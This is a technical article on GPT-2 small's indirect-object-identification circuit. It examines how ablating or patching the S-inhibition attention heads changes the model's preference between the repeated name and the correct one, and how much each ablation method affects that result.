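# Repeated-name copying in GPT-2 small after its inhibition heads are removed

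## The name-completion task, the heads that solve it and what removing them means

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a sentence-completion task and a common test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the workings of its parts. Each prompt names two people, names one of them again as the giver of something, and stops where the receiver's name belongs. For example, "Mary" is the right next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019, nearly always gives the receiver's name a higher probability than the giver's.

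Part of the explanation is that a handful of components steer the model away from "John". Without them, the model might answer "John", since the prompt contains that name twice and "Mary" only once. It could also still favour "Mary", but less strongly, or have no preference between the two names. Telling these outcomes apart requires some notation and a clear definition of what it means to remove a component.

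### The prompts and their labels

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this form of the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with common places, common objects and names from a list of 100 English first names. Each of these words is a single token, the unit of text that the model reads and predicts.

In the example, "Mary" is the indirect object (IO) and "John" is the subject (S). The first "John", in the opening clause, is S1, and the second, in the main clause, is S2. END is the last position, here the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) still uses all four position labels.

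The names also come in two orders. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave…", the IO comes first, and the names follow the pattern ABBA once the answer is filled in. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…", the pattern is BABA. A good test set contains both orders, because a model that always picked the first name would be right on every ABBA prompt and wrong on every BABA prompt.

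### Heads, the residual stream and logits

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. For each token in the prompt, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds its output to it.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. At END, for example, a head forms a query from the stream and compares it with a key at END and at every earlier position. These comparisons produce weights that sum to one, and the head "attends to" a position when its weight is large. The head then adds information from the positions, in proportion to their weights, to the stream at END. So a head has two separable jobs, setting the weights and determining what information to write. The other components of a layer, the multilayer perceptrons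 (MLPs), transform the stream at each position using only the information already there.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at END into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, and we say the model "prefers" the name with the higher logit. Because the stream is a sum, we can also calculate, to a good approximation, how much each head added to the logit of "Mary" or "John".

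### How the circuit picks the name

Wang and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a part of the network that accounts for one behaviour. Their IOI circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers starting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Function in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | S2 | Attend to S1 and mark S2 as a repeat |
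| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | Write there which token came before |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | S2 | Attend to the token after S1 and mark S2 as a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Read S2 and turn the name movers away from S |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attend to IO and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
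| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | Mostly take over name copying when the name movers are gone |

The process starts at the second "John" (S2), where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". A parallel route takes two steps. Previous token heads copy "John" into the residual stream at "went", the word after the first "John", and induction heads at S2 use that copy to find "went". On ordinary text, an induction head would use this match to predict "went" again. In this circuit, its useful output is a signal at S2 that the name has occurred before, and where.

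S-inhibition heads move the mark to END. On average, they place 0.51 of their attention from END on S2, and their output at END enters the queries of the name movers. Wang and colleagues found two signals in this output. The token signal carries the identity of the repeated name, while the stronger position signal carries the position of its first mention, regardless of the name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the position signal as an instruction not to attend to whichever name in the opening clause, first or second, is S.

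With attention to "John" thus reduced, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately from the attention. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through a head's output weights as if the head attended only to that position, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was in over 95% of cases for each of the three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head.

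A name mover would copy "John" just as well as "Mary" if it attended to "John", and only the signal from the S-inhibition heads makes it attend to "Mary" instead. It is therefore reasonable to expect the model to write "John" without that signal, but this also assumes that the name movers (or some other heads) would then attend *more* to "John" than to "Mary".

Two classes of late heads complicate any removal. The negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues speculate hedges against confident mistakes. The backup heads contribute little while the name movers are intact, but they compensate so well that removing all three name movers reduces the model's preference by only about 5%.

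TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that gives access to a model's internals, is a cruder replication that finds the same outline. It runs eight IOI prompts and measures which name the stream at END favours after each layer. The stream favours neither name until layer 7. The attention heads in layer 9 add almost all of the preference for the right name, and layers 10 and 11 reduce it slightly. The tutorial also finds that the deciding information is at S2 in the early layers and moves to END in layers 7 and 8, the layers that contain the S-inhibition heads.

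Wang and colleagues did not explain what the MLPs contribute, and they omitted some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. Nothing here depends on those details, but the MLPs do keep running in every experiment that removes heads.

### Measuring the preference

The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S at END. To get probabilities from logits the model exponentiates each logit $z$ and divides by the same total for every token. In a ratio of two probabilities the total cancels, which leaves

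$$z_{\text{IO}} - z_{\text{S}} = \ln \frac{p(\text{IO})}{p(\text{S})}.$$

The logit difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds between the two names. In one TransformerLens example, John and Mary have gone to the store and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and "John" a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54%. The logit difference is 2.74, and $e^{2.74}$ is about 15.5, which matches the ratio of the two probabilities up to rounding. A difference of zero means even odds, and a difference of −1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the repeated name.

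Papers differ in the order of subtraction. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines the difference as S minus IO, so a positive value means a preference for the repeated name. Below, a positive difference always means a preference for the correct name.

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between IO and S in the intact model across 100,000 prompts, or odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favor of IO. IO had a higher logit than S on 99.3% of the prompts. The mean probability of IO was only 49%. Given the odds between the two names, most of the remaining probability must go to other words.

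The gap between those last two figures explains why reports of GPT-2 small's "accuracy" on this task disagree. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) found IO above S in about 99% of its examples but an accuracy of about 91%, and notes that a third token can have a higher logit than both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% in its own run. Neither accuracy figure contradicts the 99.3%, which comes from comparing only the two names. Recent work often uses the two-name comparison. For example, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) counts a prompt as correct when the right name's logit exceeds the other's.

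The difference varies widely around its mean of 3.56. The eight prompts in the TransformerLens tutorial average 3.55 but range from 1.72 to 5.77. For some names, the unmodified model has almost no average preference. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* found a mean difference of 0.018, with a standard deviation of 1.19, when the subject is Lisa and the indirect object is Katie, so the model prefers "Lisa" on many of those prompts.

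Some of the spread comes from a bias towards "John" that is the same for every prompt. "John" is a more frequent token than "Mary", and the final normalisation step in GPT-2 small adds about 1 to the logit of "John" relative to "Mary", according to TransformerLens. If an experiment removed all information about which name appears twice, this bias alone would give a logit difference of about −1 on the Mary-and-John prompt, which looks like a preference for the repeated name. On the twin prompt, where Mary does the giving, it would give about +1. The tutorial runs every prompt with its twin so that the bias cancels. A negative value from a single sentence, or from a set of sentences without their twins, is weak evidence that the model prefers the repeated name.

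### What it means to remove a head

Researchers remove a head by overwriting its output while the model runs. What they write in its place decides what the experiment can show.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. This removes the information specific to the prompt, but also the part of the output that is the same for every prompt. Later layers may depend on this constant part as they would on a fixed bias. If the model predicts "John" after zero ablation, the cause may therefore be disruption in later layers rather than the loss of information about names. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and found the results noisy.

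Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, so its effect depends on which prompts are used. Wang and colleagues kept their templates but put in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Mark went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and averaged over prompts with the same template. This average removes information that varies between the prompts, such as which name a head is copying, but keeps what they share, such as the grammar or the fact that the head is copying a name. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would also have kept the information that *some* name occurs twice, because that is true of every IOI prompt.

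Mean ablation therefore replaces an S-inhibition head's output with its typical output on sentences in which no name appears twice. This average doesn't push the model toward or away from "John" in particular. It could still favor the first or second name in the sentence, but across both name orders that would help S as often as IO. The rest of the model still receives the actual prompt, in which "John" appears twice, and any head outside the ablated set can still use the repetition. This makes mean ablation the closest match to the experiment needed to answer the question about "John".

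Patching replaces a head's output with the output that the same head produces on another prompt. In the TransformerLens tutorial, the other prompt is the twin, in which Mary does the giving. Measured with the original answers, the original prompts score 3.55 and the twins score −3.55. A patch from the twin to the original therefore removes the information that John is the repeated name and inserts the information that Mary is. If the patched model then answers "John", it is using the inserted information as it normally would, so the result is not evidence about what the model would do without any information about which name is repeated.

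Path patching is a narrower form of patching that Wang and colleagues devised to find their circuit. They run the model on an IOI prompt and on a three-name version of it, hold every other head at its original output, and let the changed output of one head reach only a chosen destination, such as the queries of the name movers. Then they recompute everything after that destination. This isolates one connection, and it showed, for example, that the S-inhibition heads affect the answer by changing which tokens the name movers attend to.

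With any of these methods, testing a single head reveals little. *Same behavior, different mechanism* exchanged heads between prompts with different answers, over 1,024 prompt pairs, and measured how far the logit difference moved toward the other prompt's answer. No single head in GPT-2 small moved it more than 7.3% of the way, and no pair moved it more than 46.6%. An experiment that removes one head and finds "Mary" still well ahead is therefore a weak test, and removing whole classes of heads is more informative.

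The chosen heads can be removed from the full model or from the circuit alone. In full-model ablation, everything except the chosen heads works as usual. In circuit-only ablation, the experimenter first mean-ablates every head outside the published circuit, and the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit does not use them, and then removes the chosen heads. Wang and colleagues write $F(M \setminus K)$ for the mean logit difference of the full model $M$ without a set of heads $K$, and $F(C \setminus K)$ for that of the circuit $C$ without the same set.

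With no further heads removed, the circuit alone reaches 87% of the full model's score of 3.56. That does not guarantee the two scores will stay close after a removal. If a model contained two identical circuits, either of which could do the task, each alone would match the full model perfectly. But if researchers had found only one and removed it, the circuit-only score would collapse while the full model carried on with the other. For the IOI circuit, the two scores stayed close when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. However, a search for sets whose removal would make the scores differ found gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the full model's original score.

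Claims about what GPT-2 small does by default concern the full model, so circuit-only results are less direct evidence about them. Circuit-only results could also miss a real preference for "John" if a head outside the 26 copies the repeated name, because circuit-only ablation disables that head before the experiment begins.

### Shift, indifference and reversal

The question is how the logit difference at END changes when we remove either the heads that keep GPT-2 small from predicting the repeated name or the heads that copy the answer to the output. There are three possible outcomes.

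A *shift* is a smaller positive difference. If 3.56 falls to 1.5, the odds fall from about 35 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. The removed heads clearly mattered, but the model still gives the right name the higher logit. *Indifference* is a difference near zero. When Wang and colleagues removed the four S-inhibition heads from the circuit, a difference of 0.24 remained, or odds of about 1.3 to 1, which is close to indifference. A *reversal* is a negative difference, where the model gives the repeated name the higher logit.

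Only a logit difference below zero shows a preference for the repeated name, John. A model whose logit difference falls from 3.56 to zero has lost the information it needs to choose between the names. The fall is arithmetically a shift toward John, which makes it easy to misreport as the model now copying John.

Even a mean near zero can arise in more than one way. The model might be close to even on each prompt, or it might strongly favour the first name in every sentence. In a balanced set, the first name is S in half the prompts and IO in the other half, so these preferences would cancel. Separate results for each name order would distinguish the two cases, but the share of prompts on which S beats IO would not, since it can be about 50% in both.

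Calling the repeated name the model's *default answer* suggests that the preference for it is always present and shows when the override is removed. To be testable, this has to mean at least that the full model reliably prefers S to IO, in both name orders, after an experiment removes the information about which name to avoid without adding anything that points to S. Patches from a twin prompt fail this condition because they insert a reason to avoid IO. Zero ablation is doubtful because of the damage it can do. The preference should also have an identifiable source, with one or more heads that read an earlier mention of "John" and write "John" into the prediction at END. Otherwise, an apparent preference for S might come from token frequencies or a disrupted layer.

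There is a reasonable argument for expecting such a default. According to TransformerLens, a very small model could plausibly learn to look for names at "to" and predict one of them, while counting how often each name occurred is much harder. Attention of 0.3 on each of two mentions of "John" produces the same head output as attention of 0.6 on a single mention. By the same reasoning, a head that spread its attention evenly over all three name mentions would give "John" two thirds of it and "Mary" one third, and so would favour "John" without any mechanism for detecting repetition. Only experiments can show whether the heads of GPT-2 small spread their attention this way once the S-inhibition signal is gone.

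Finally, the logit difference compares only two names out of the whole vocabulary. On the milk prompt, the strongest competitors of "Mary" include "the" at 4.67%, "John" at 4.54%, "them" at 4.11% and "his" at 2.73%. If an ablation cut "Mary" from 70% to 2% and "John" from 4.54% to 3%, the logit difference would drop to about −0.4, which is a reversal by the definition above. But "John" would be a third less likely than before, and the model's next word would probably be "the". A negative logit difference shows only that S is now more likely than IO. To show that the model has started to produce the repeated name, an experiment also has to report the probability of S or its rank among all tokens.

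## Removing the S-inhibition heads

Removing the S-inhibition heads from GPT-2 small shifts the name movers' attention back to "John" and lowers the logit difference, as expected if these heads keep the model from answering "John". But in the published figures, the logit difference only falls to just above zero, so the model has almost no preference between the names.

### Where the name movers attend without the signal

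Wang and colleagues found the four heads by working backwards from the name movers. A name mover computes its query, keys and values from the residual stream, and the values are the information it copies. The copying test had already shown that the values carry names. The keys at "Mary" probably contain little that is specific to the task, because "Mary" appears before any name has occurred twice, so the query was the remaining input to investigate.

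Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that influence the name movers' queries. They took each earlier head's output on a three-name prompt, such as the one about Alice, Mark and Paul, and let it reach only those queries. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) significantly lowered the logit difference through this path, on average over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They plotted the drop for each head but did not give the numbers.

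This patch is close to a pure removal. No name occurs twice in the three-name prompt, so the heads' output should contain no information about the position of a repeated name. The name it carries is most likely "Paul", which isn't in the original prompt. The patch should not turn the name movers away from "Mary" in particular.

When Wang and colleagues patched all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". As before, they plotted the change but gave no numbers in the text. They also found that the token and position signals together account for the whole average difference between the name movers' attention to IO and to S1. If that is right, a name mover that receives neither signal should attend about equally to the first mention of each name.

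*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) measures this for name mover 9.9 with an "inhibition score", the head's attention to IO minus its attention to S1. A score of 1 means full attention to "Mary", −1 means full attention to the first "John", and 0 means equal attention to both. In the unedited model, the score averages about 0.7.

Merullo and colleagues lowered the inhibition score by editing the model's weights. The matrix that determines what a head writes is a sum of 64 simpler matrices, or components, each of which writes along a single direction in the residual stream. They calculated from the weights alone how strongly each component connects to the query of head 9.9. In each S-inhibition head, one or two components stood out. Deleting the most strongly connected component from a single head generally reduced the inhibition score by 7–14%, though the same edit to head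 7.3 had little effect.

Larger edits to all four heads had much larger effects. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the best-connected component of each head and deleted the other 63, the score fell to 0.3. When they kept only the component that each head writes most strongly, which is generally not the one that carries the inhibition signal, the score fell to 0.04.

The last of these edits is nearly a zero ablation of the four heads and leaves the rest of the model intact. After this edit, head 9.9 attends almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John". This agrees with the prediction from Wang and colleagues' two signals, and is evidence against the idea that the name movers would attend mainly to the first "John" once the inhibition was removed.

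However, the inhibition score doesn't count attention to the second "John". A name mover copies "John" from S2 as well as from S1, so the score can be zero even when total attention to "John" exceeds attention to "Mary". We need the logits to find out which name the model gives the higher probability.

Path patching doesn't fully answer this either, because it changes only the name movers' queries. The backup and negative name movers still receive the S-inhibition heads' original output. Removing that output everywhere is a stronger test.

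### Removing all four heads from the circuit

Wang and colleagues report such a test in an appendix, where they check that every head in their circuit contributes something. They mean-ablated a group of heads in the isolated circuit, put one back and measured how much of the logit difference returned. The table below rearranges their results for the S-inhibition heads and converts each mean logit difference $d$ to odds with $e^d$.

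| S-inhibition heads still in the circuit | Mean logit difference | Odds, IO to S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 7.3 only | 0.43 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 8.6 only | 0.86 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 7.9 only | 0.92 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 8.10 only | 1.01 | 2.7 to 1 |
| All four | 2.62 or 3.10 (see below) | 14 to 1 or 22 to 1 |

The intact model, at 3.56, has odds of about 35 to 1.

The last row has two values because the paper is inconsistent. Its main text puts the circuit's score 0.46 below the full model's, which gives 3.10. The appendix table starts from 2.62 in the row for head 9.9. Only head 9.9 is missing in that row, so the starting value should be the score of the whole circuit. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from another sample of prompts or a slightly different version of the circuit.

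The figures above are for the 26-head circuit. In the abstract of the later version, published at ICLR in 2023, Wang and colleagues count 28 heads, and the same ablation in a 28-head circuit could give somewhat different figures.

The main result hardly depends on which baseline is right. Removing the four heads eliminates 91% of the circuit's logit difference if the circuit starts at 2.62 and 92% if it starts at 3.10. This is a very large shift towards "John", but the mean logit difference stays positive, so the circuit still slightly favours "Mary", at odds of 1.3 to 1.

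The heads contribute unequally. Restoring head 8.10 adds 0.77 to the logit difference, 7.9 adds 0.68 and 8.6 adds 0.62, while 7.3 adds only 0.19. The small value for 7.3 fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that editing this head alone has little effect on attention.

The four gains sum to 2.26, close to the 2.38 difference between 0.24 and 2.62, so the heads' effects are almost additive with the 2.62 baseline. With the 3.10 baseline, about a fifth of the total effect appears only when several of the heads are present together.

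*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes the role of the S-inhibition heads as cooperative. It found that edge attribution patching, a fast method for estimating the importance of each connection in a model, gives these heads low scores, so an automated search that keeps only the highest-scoring connections misses some of them. The circuits this method found at 94% sparsity still had a logit difference of 3.13. A circuit can therefore score well without all four heads, and a test that leaves one or two of them in place can greatly understate their combined effect.

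Removing the heads that supply the S-inhibition heads with information has a similar effect, as expected. The circuit's logit difference is 1.31 without the previous token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads and 0.60 without the duplicate token heads. These values are higher than the 0.24 measured without the S-inhibition heads, probably because the signal reaches S2 by two parallel routes and each removal cuts only one. The lowest mean in the appendix table is 0.24, so none of the removals listed there makes the mean negative.

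#### Copying "John" without preferring it

The model could be indifferent between the names because the name movers copy neither name or because they copy both about equally. The attention results favour the second explanation, since the name movers attend more to the first "John" after the patch. If so, these heads would add much more to the logit of "John" than they normally do, even though the model as a whole doesn't prefer that name.

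Removing the heads could make the model answer with the repeated name much more often. In the intact model, "Mary"-type answers have a mean probability of 49%, and at odds of 35 to 1 "John"-type answers would have between 1% and 2%. If the two names kept their combined share after the ablation, the repeated name would have a probability of about 22% at odds of 1.3 to 1. This is only an illustration, because Wang and colleagues report no probabilities for the ablated circuit, and some of the probability might go to words such as "the" or "them" instead.

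The result also bears on the counting argument for a default. If the name movers attended equally to all three name mentions, "John" would get two thirds of their attention and the logit difference should be clearly negative. The mean difference is 0.24, which suggests that their attention is uneven. They may attend little to the second "John", or copy less from it.

Other heads might also mask a preference for "John". *Copy Suppression* (2023) shows that, across GPT-2 small's training text, the main role of negative name mover 10.7 is to lower the logit of a token that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. If name movers 9.6 and 9.9 start to predict "John", head 10.7 should therefore start to suppress it. Later parts of a model can compensate for an ablation, which is called self-repair, and the paper attributes 39% of self-repair in one setting to this suppression.

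This suppression could well reduce a preference for "John" after the S-inhibition heads are removed. It is a less convincing explanation for a positive mean, because it would have to more than cancel that preference to produce a slight preference for "Mary". Removing the S-inhibition heads and the two negative name movers together would settle whether suppression explains the positive mean, but the appendix table has no row for that combination.

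### How often "John" wins when the mean is 0.24

We can't infer from the mean logit difference how often the repeated name has the higher logit. Here that could happen on anywhere from almost none to nearly half of the prompts, depending on how much the logit difference varies across them.

If the differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.24, S would score higher on fewer than 1% of prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, and on about 40% with a standard deviation of 1. In the intact model, S scores higher on 0.7% of prompts and the mean difference is 3.56, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.45 if those differences are also normally distributed. If the ablation left that spread unchanged, S would score higher on about 43% of prompts.

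Variengien, one of Wang's co-authors, found an even larger spread after a different intervention. He tested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, a method that replaces every activation the proposed explanation treats as irrelevant with one from another prompt. When he preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, the logit difference was 0.831 ± 2.127. If the second number is a standard deviation and the distribution is roughly normal, S would have the higher logit on about 35% of prompts despite the positive mean. Variengien wrote that he didn't really know how to interpret the numbers. The experiment doesn't remove the S-inhibition heads, so it shows only how wide the spread can be.

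Prompts on which "John" wins are not by themselves evidence of a mechanism that favours repeated names, because GPT-2 small also has a fixed bias towards "John". With only 0.24 left to oppose it, this bias could make "John" win whether the giver is John or Mary. The half of the prompts with John as the giver would then look like repeated-name copying, and the half with Mary as the giver would look like correct answers.

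Comparing each prompt with its twin separates these cases. If the model ranks "John" above "Mary" in both, it is biased towards the token "John". If it ranks the giver's name higher in both, it is biased towards the repeated name. The mean of 0.24 rules out a strong bias towards the repeated name on average, but one could still exist for some templates or for one of the two name orders.

### What happens in the intact model

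Everything in the table comes from the isolated circuit. A claim about the model's default answer needs the same removal in the intact model.

Wang and colleagues ran this experiment when they compared the circuit with the full model, one class of heads at a time. They describe the gap between the two scores as small for every class, including the S-inhibition heads, but they plot the results without giving values.

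The gap between the two scores after the S-inhibition heads are removed is described only as small. With nothing removed, the gap is 0.46. If it were equally large after the removal, the full model's score would be 0.70 if it was the higher of the two, or −0.22 if it was the lower. The positive value is more likely because the full model scores higher when nothing is removed. The word "small" is too imprecise to establish the sign of a number this close to zero, but it does make a strong reversal, to −2 for example, unlikely.

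Neither Wang and colleagues nor any later replication is known to have published a value for GPT-2 small with only these four heads removed. No published figures are known for the probability of S after the ablation or the share of prompts on which S wins. The experiment takes little compute on so small a model, so someone may well have unpublished figures.

Some recent work comes close. *ObserverBench* (2026) tests methods for predicting the effect of an intervention, and one of its experiments ablates sets of heads in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. It measures the loss for each prompt $i$ and each set of removed heads $m$:

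$$Y_i(m) = LD_{i,\text{clean}} - LD_{i,\text{ablate}(m)}.$$

Here $LD$ is the logit difference, so the repeated name wins after the ablation exactly when the loss exceeds the prompt's original $LD$. This measurement suits counting reversals, but the sets contain name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers, and no S-inhibition heads. *Detection Without Suppression* does ablate S-inhibition heads, but in Pythia, another family of language models, and over the course of training.

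The circuit and the full model may also disagree because isolating the circuit can change how its heads attend. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) compared the heads' attention in the isolated circuit and in the full model on prompts where both names occur twice. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 favoured the second mention of the subject much more strongly in the circuit than in the model, while head 8.10 behaved almost the same in both.

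The effect may be smaller on ordinary IOI prompts, which have no second mention of IO to compete for attention. It would also matter more for the rows that keep one S-inhibition head than for the 0.24, where all four are removed. The 0.24 depends on the name movers, whose attention could differ between the circuit and the model for similar reasons.

The best direct evidence from the intact model is therefore Merullo and colleagues' attention score of 0.04. It agrees with the circuit result, but it covers only one name mover, leaves out S2 and measures attention instead of the model's answer.

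### How the result depends on the ablation method

The choice of replacement matters more than usual when the outcome is near zero, because a small side effect could change its sign. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates a head's output into a reference mean $\mu$ and a part $\delta(x)$ that varies with the prompt $x$. In these terms the intact output and its three common replacements are

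$$\begin{aligned}
\text{intact:} &\quad \mu + \delta(x)\\
\text{zero ablation:} &\quad 0\\
\text{mean ablation:} &\quad \mu\\
\text{resample ablation:} &\quad \mu + \delta(x')
\end{aligned}$$

where $x'$ is another prompt, chosen at random. Resample ablation gives later layers an output that the head really produces on some prompt, but one that carries the wrong prompt's information.

#### Zero ablation

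Because zero ablation also removes $\mu$, it can disrupt later layers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cuts models down to the parts that a task needs, found that zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance. It attributes this to later layers receiving inputs unlike those they normally get.

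*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing zero with the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss. By construction, this constant can't raise the average loss more than zero does. But it may still favour one of the two names, because it is chosen for its effect on the loss, not on the logit difference.

*Thinking Sparks!* still used zero ablation in its experiments, partly because mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output. On that reading, a negative logit difference after zero-ablating the S-inhibition heads would show that the model needs their complete output, but not that losing information about "John" caused the reversal.

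The problem may be milder than usual for these heads. Merullo and colleagues found that the component carrying the position signal has one sign when the model should avoid the first name and the opposite sign when it should avoid the second, so zero is a roughly neutral value. Zero and mean ablation should therefore remove the signal in much the same way and differ mainly in how they affect the rest of the heads' output.

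#### Mean ablation

The result of mean ablation depends on the reference prompts, and a poor choice could leave the most important signal in place. If a researcher averaged the S-inhibition heads over ordinary IOI prompts, separately for each template and name order, the repeated name would be in the same place in every prompt of a group. The average would retain the position signal, and the model could still prefer "Mary" after the heads that steer it away from "John" had supposedly been removed. The three-name prompts avoid this because they contain no repeated name whose position the average could retain.

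#### Resample ablation

Resampling from three-name prompts should also remove the signal, apart from the identity of an unrelated name such as "Paul". Resampling from another IOI prompt instead supplies a position signal, which is correct if that prompt has the names in the same order and wrong if it has them in the opposite order.

Two of Wang and colleagues' patching results make it possible to estimate the outcome in the intact model. They replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with output from IOI prompts with random other names. The mean logit difference was 2.45 when the order of the roles was the same and −1.96 when it was reversed. Someone who drew the replacement prompts equally from both orders would therefore get a mean of

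$$\frac{2.45 + (-1.96)}{2} \approx 0.25.$$

This is almost the same as the 0.24 from the isolated circuit. The match is partly luck, because the circuit's own baseline is uncertain, but it supports the view that the intact model also ends up near zero when the heads carry no consistent information about which name to avoid.

The two means come about differently, however. Under resampling, the model would predict "Mary" over "John" fairly strongly in half the cases and "John" over "Mary" fairly strongly in the rest, because the replacement supplies a definite signal each time. Under mean ablation with three-name prompts, the signal should be absent from every prompt. The model might favor "John" about half the time in both experiments, but in the resampled model many of those predictions would come from an inserted signal that suppresses "Mary".

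## Interventions that make GPT-2 small prefer the repeated name

Reversing the S-inhibition signal makes the model clearly prefer "John", whereas removing the signal leaves the two names almost even. In the strongest case, Wang and colleagues moved the mean logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16 by changing only the output of the four S-inhibition heads. The odds went from about 35 to 1 for "Mary" to about 24 to 1 for "John". Knocking out most of the model's MLPs also makes the difference negative, at −1.1, without a reversed signal.

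GPT-2 small can therefore strongly favour the repeated name. To find out whether it does so by default, we have to look at what each experiment added to the model as well as what it removed.

### How to keep, randomise or invert each signal

The token signal makes the name movers attend less to every mention of "John", and the position signal makes them attend less to S1's position, whatever name is there. On an ordinary prompt both signals favour "Mary", so their effects are indistinguishable.

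Wang and colleagues separated the token and position signals in the S-inhibition heads' output by patching that output from altered prompts into the run on the original prompt and recomputing everything downstream. They didn't use path patching because the name movers, backup heads and negative heads respond to one another, and freezing some of them would have hidden those interactions.

The prompts were altered in three ways. The first replaces both names with random ones but keeps the pattern of repetition, which leaves the position signal correct but makes the token signal refer to a name that isn't in the original prompt. The second swaps the two names in the opening clause, which inverts the position signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. The third makes "Mary" the giver in the main clause, which inverts both signals. Combining these changes gives six datasets, including the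 unaltered one.

The table shows the interventions applied to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with Alice and Paul as the random names. The measured values are averages over the whole dataset, and a positive value always means a preference for the original IO, here "Mary".

| Prompt that supplies the S-inhibition output | Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted value |
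|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John…, John gave | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Paul…, Paul gave | original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary…, Mary gave | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary…, John gave | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Paul and Alice…, Paul gave | inverted | random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John…, Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

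The three datasets with an inverted position signal are the only ones that produce a reversal. In the fourth row, the repeated name comes first in the altered prompt, so the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the first name. The first name in the original prompt is "Mary", so the name movers shift to "John". The token signal still steers them away from "John", which probably explains why the reversal stops at −0.99. In the last row, both signals steer the name movers away from "Mary", and Wang and colleagues found that the name movers then attend to S1 and copy it.

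The position signal seems to encode where S1 stands relative to S2. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition output with output from sentences that had longer openings but the same distance between S1 and S2, the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after). They expect most of the signal to be relative in this way, but they call its exact content an open question.

The position signal comes largely from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching those heads with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal must therefore come mostly from elsewhere, most likely from S2 itself, where the S-inhibition heads can read the name directly.

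### The fitted sum and what it leaves over

The six results are close to a sum of two separate effects. Wang and colleagues set $S_{\text{pos}}$ to 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. They set $S_{\text{tok}}$ to 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for the inverted one. The logit difference is then approximately

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

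with a mean error of 7% of the unpatched value.

Inverting the position signal changes the fitted value by 2 × 2.31 = 4.62. This exceeds the original 3.55, so inverting that signal alone can reverse the preference. Inverting the token signal changes the fitted value by only 1.98, which is too little to reverse the preference. The measured changes are similar, between 4.41 and 4.93 for position and between 1.78 and 2.17 for token.

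The formula has no constant term, so it gives zero when both signals are zero. This means it assumes indifference in the case that matters for the default, so we can't use it as evidence of indifference. In the table, every measured value is 0.14 to 0.45 above its fitted value, so the formula seems to be missing a positive constant.

We can estimate that constant by averaging the six results:

$$\frac{3.55 + 2.45 + 1.77 - 0.99 - 1.96 - 3.16}{6} \approx 0.28.$$

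This works because the values of $S_{\text{pos}}$ sum to zero across the six datasets, as do those of $S_{\text{tok}}$. If the effects are additive, both signals cancel in the average and only the constant remains. Including the constant reduces the mean error from about 0.28 to about 0.10 without changing either coefficient.

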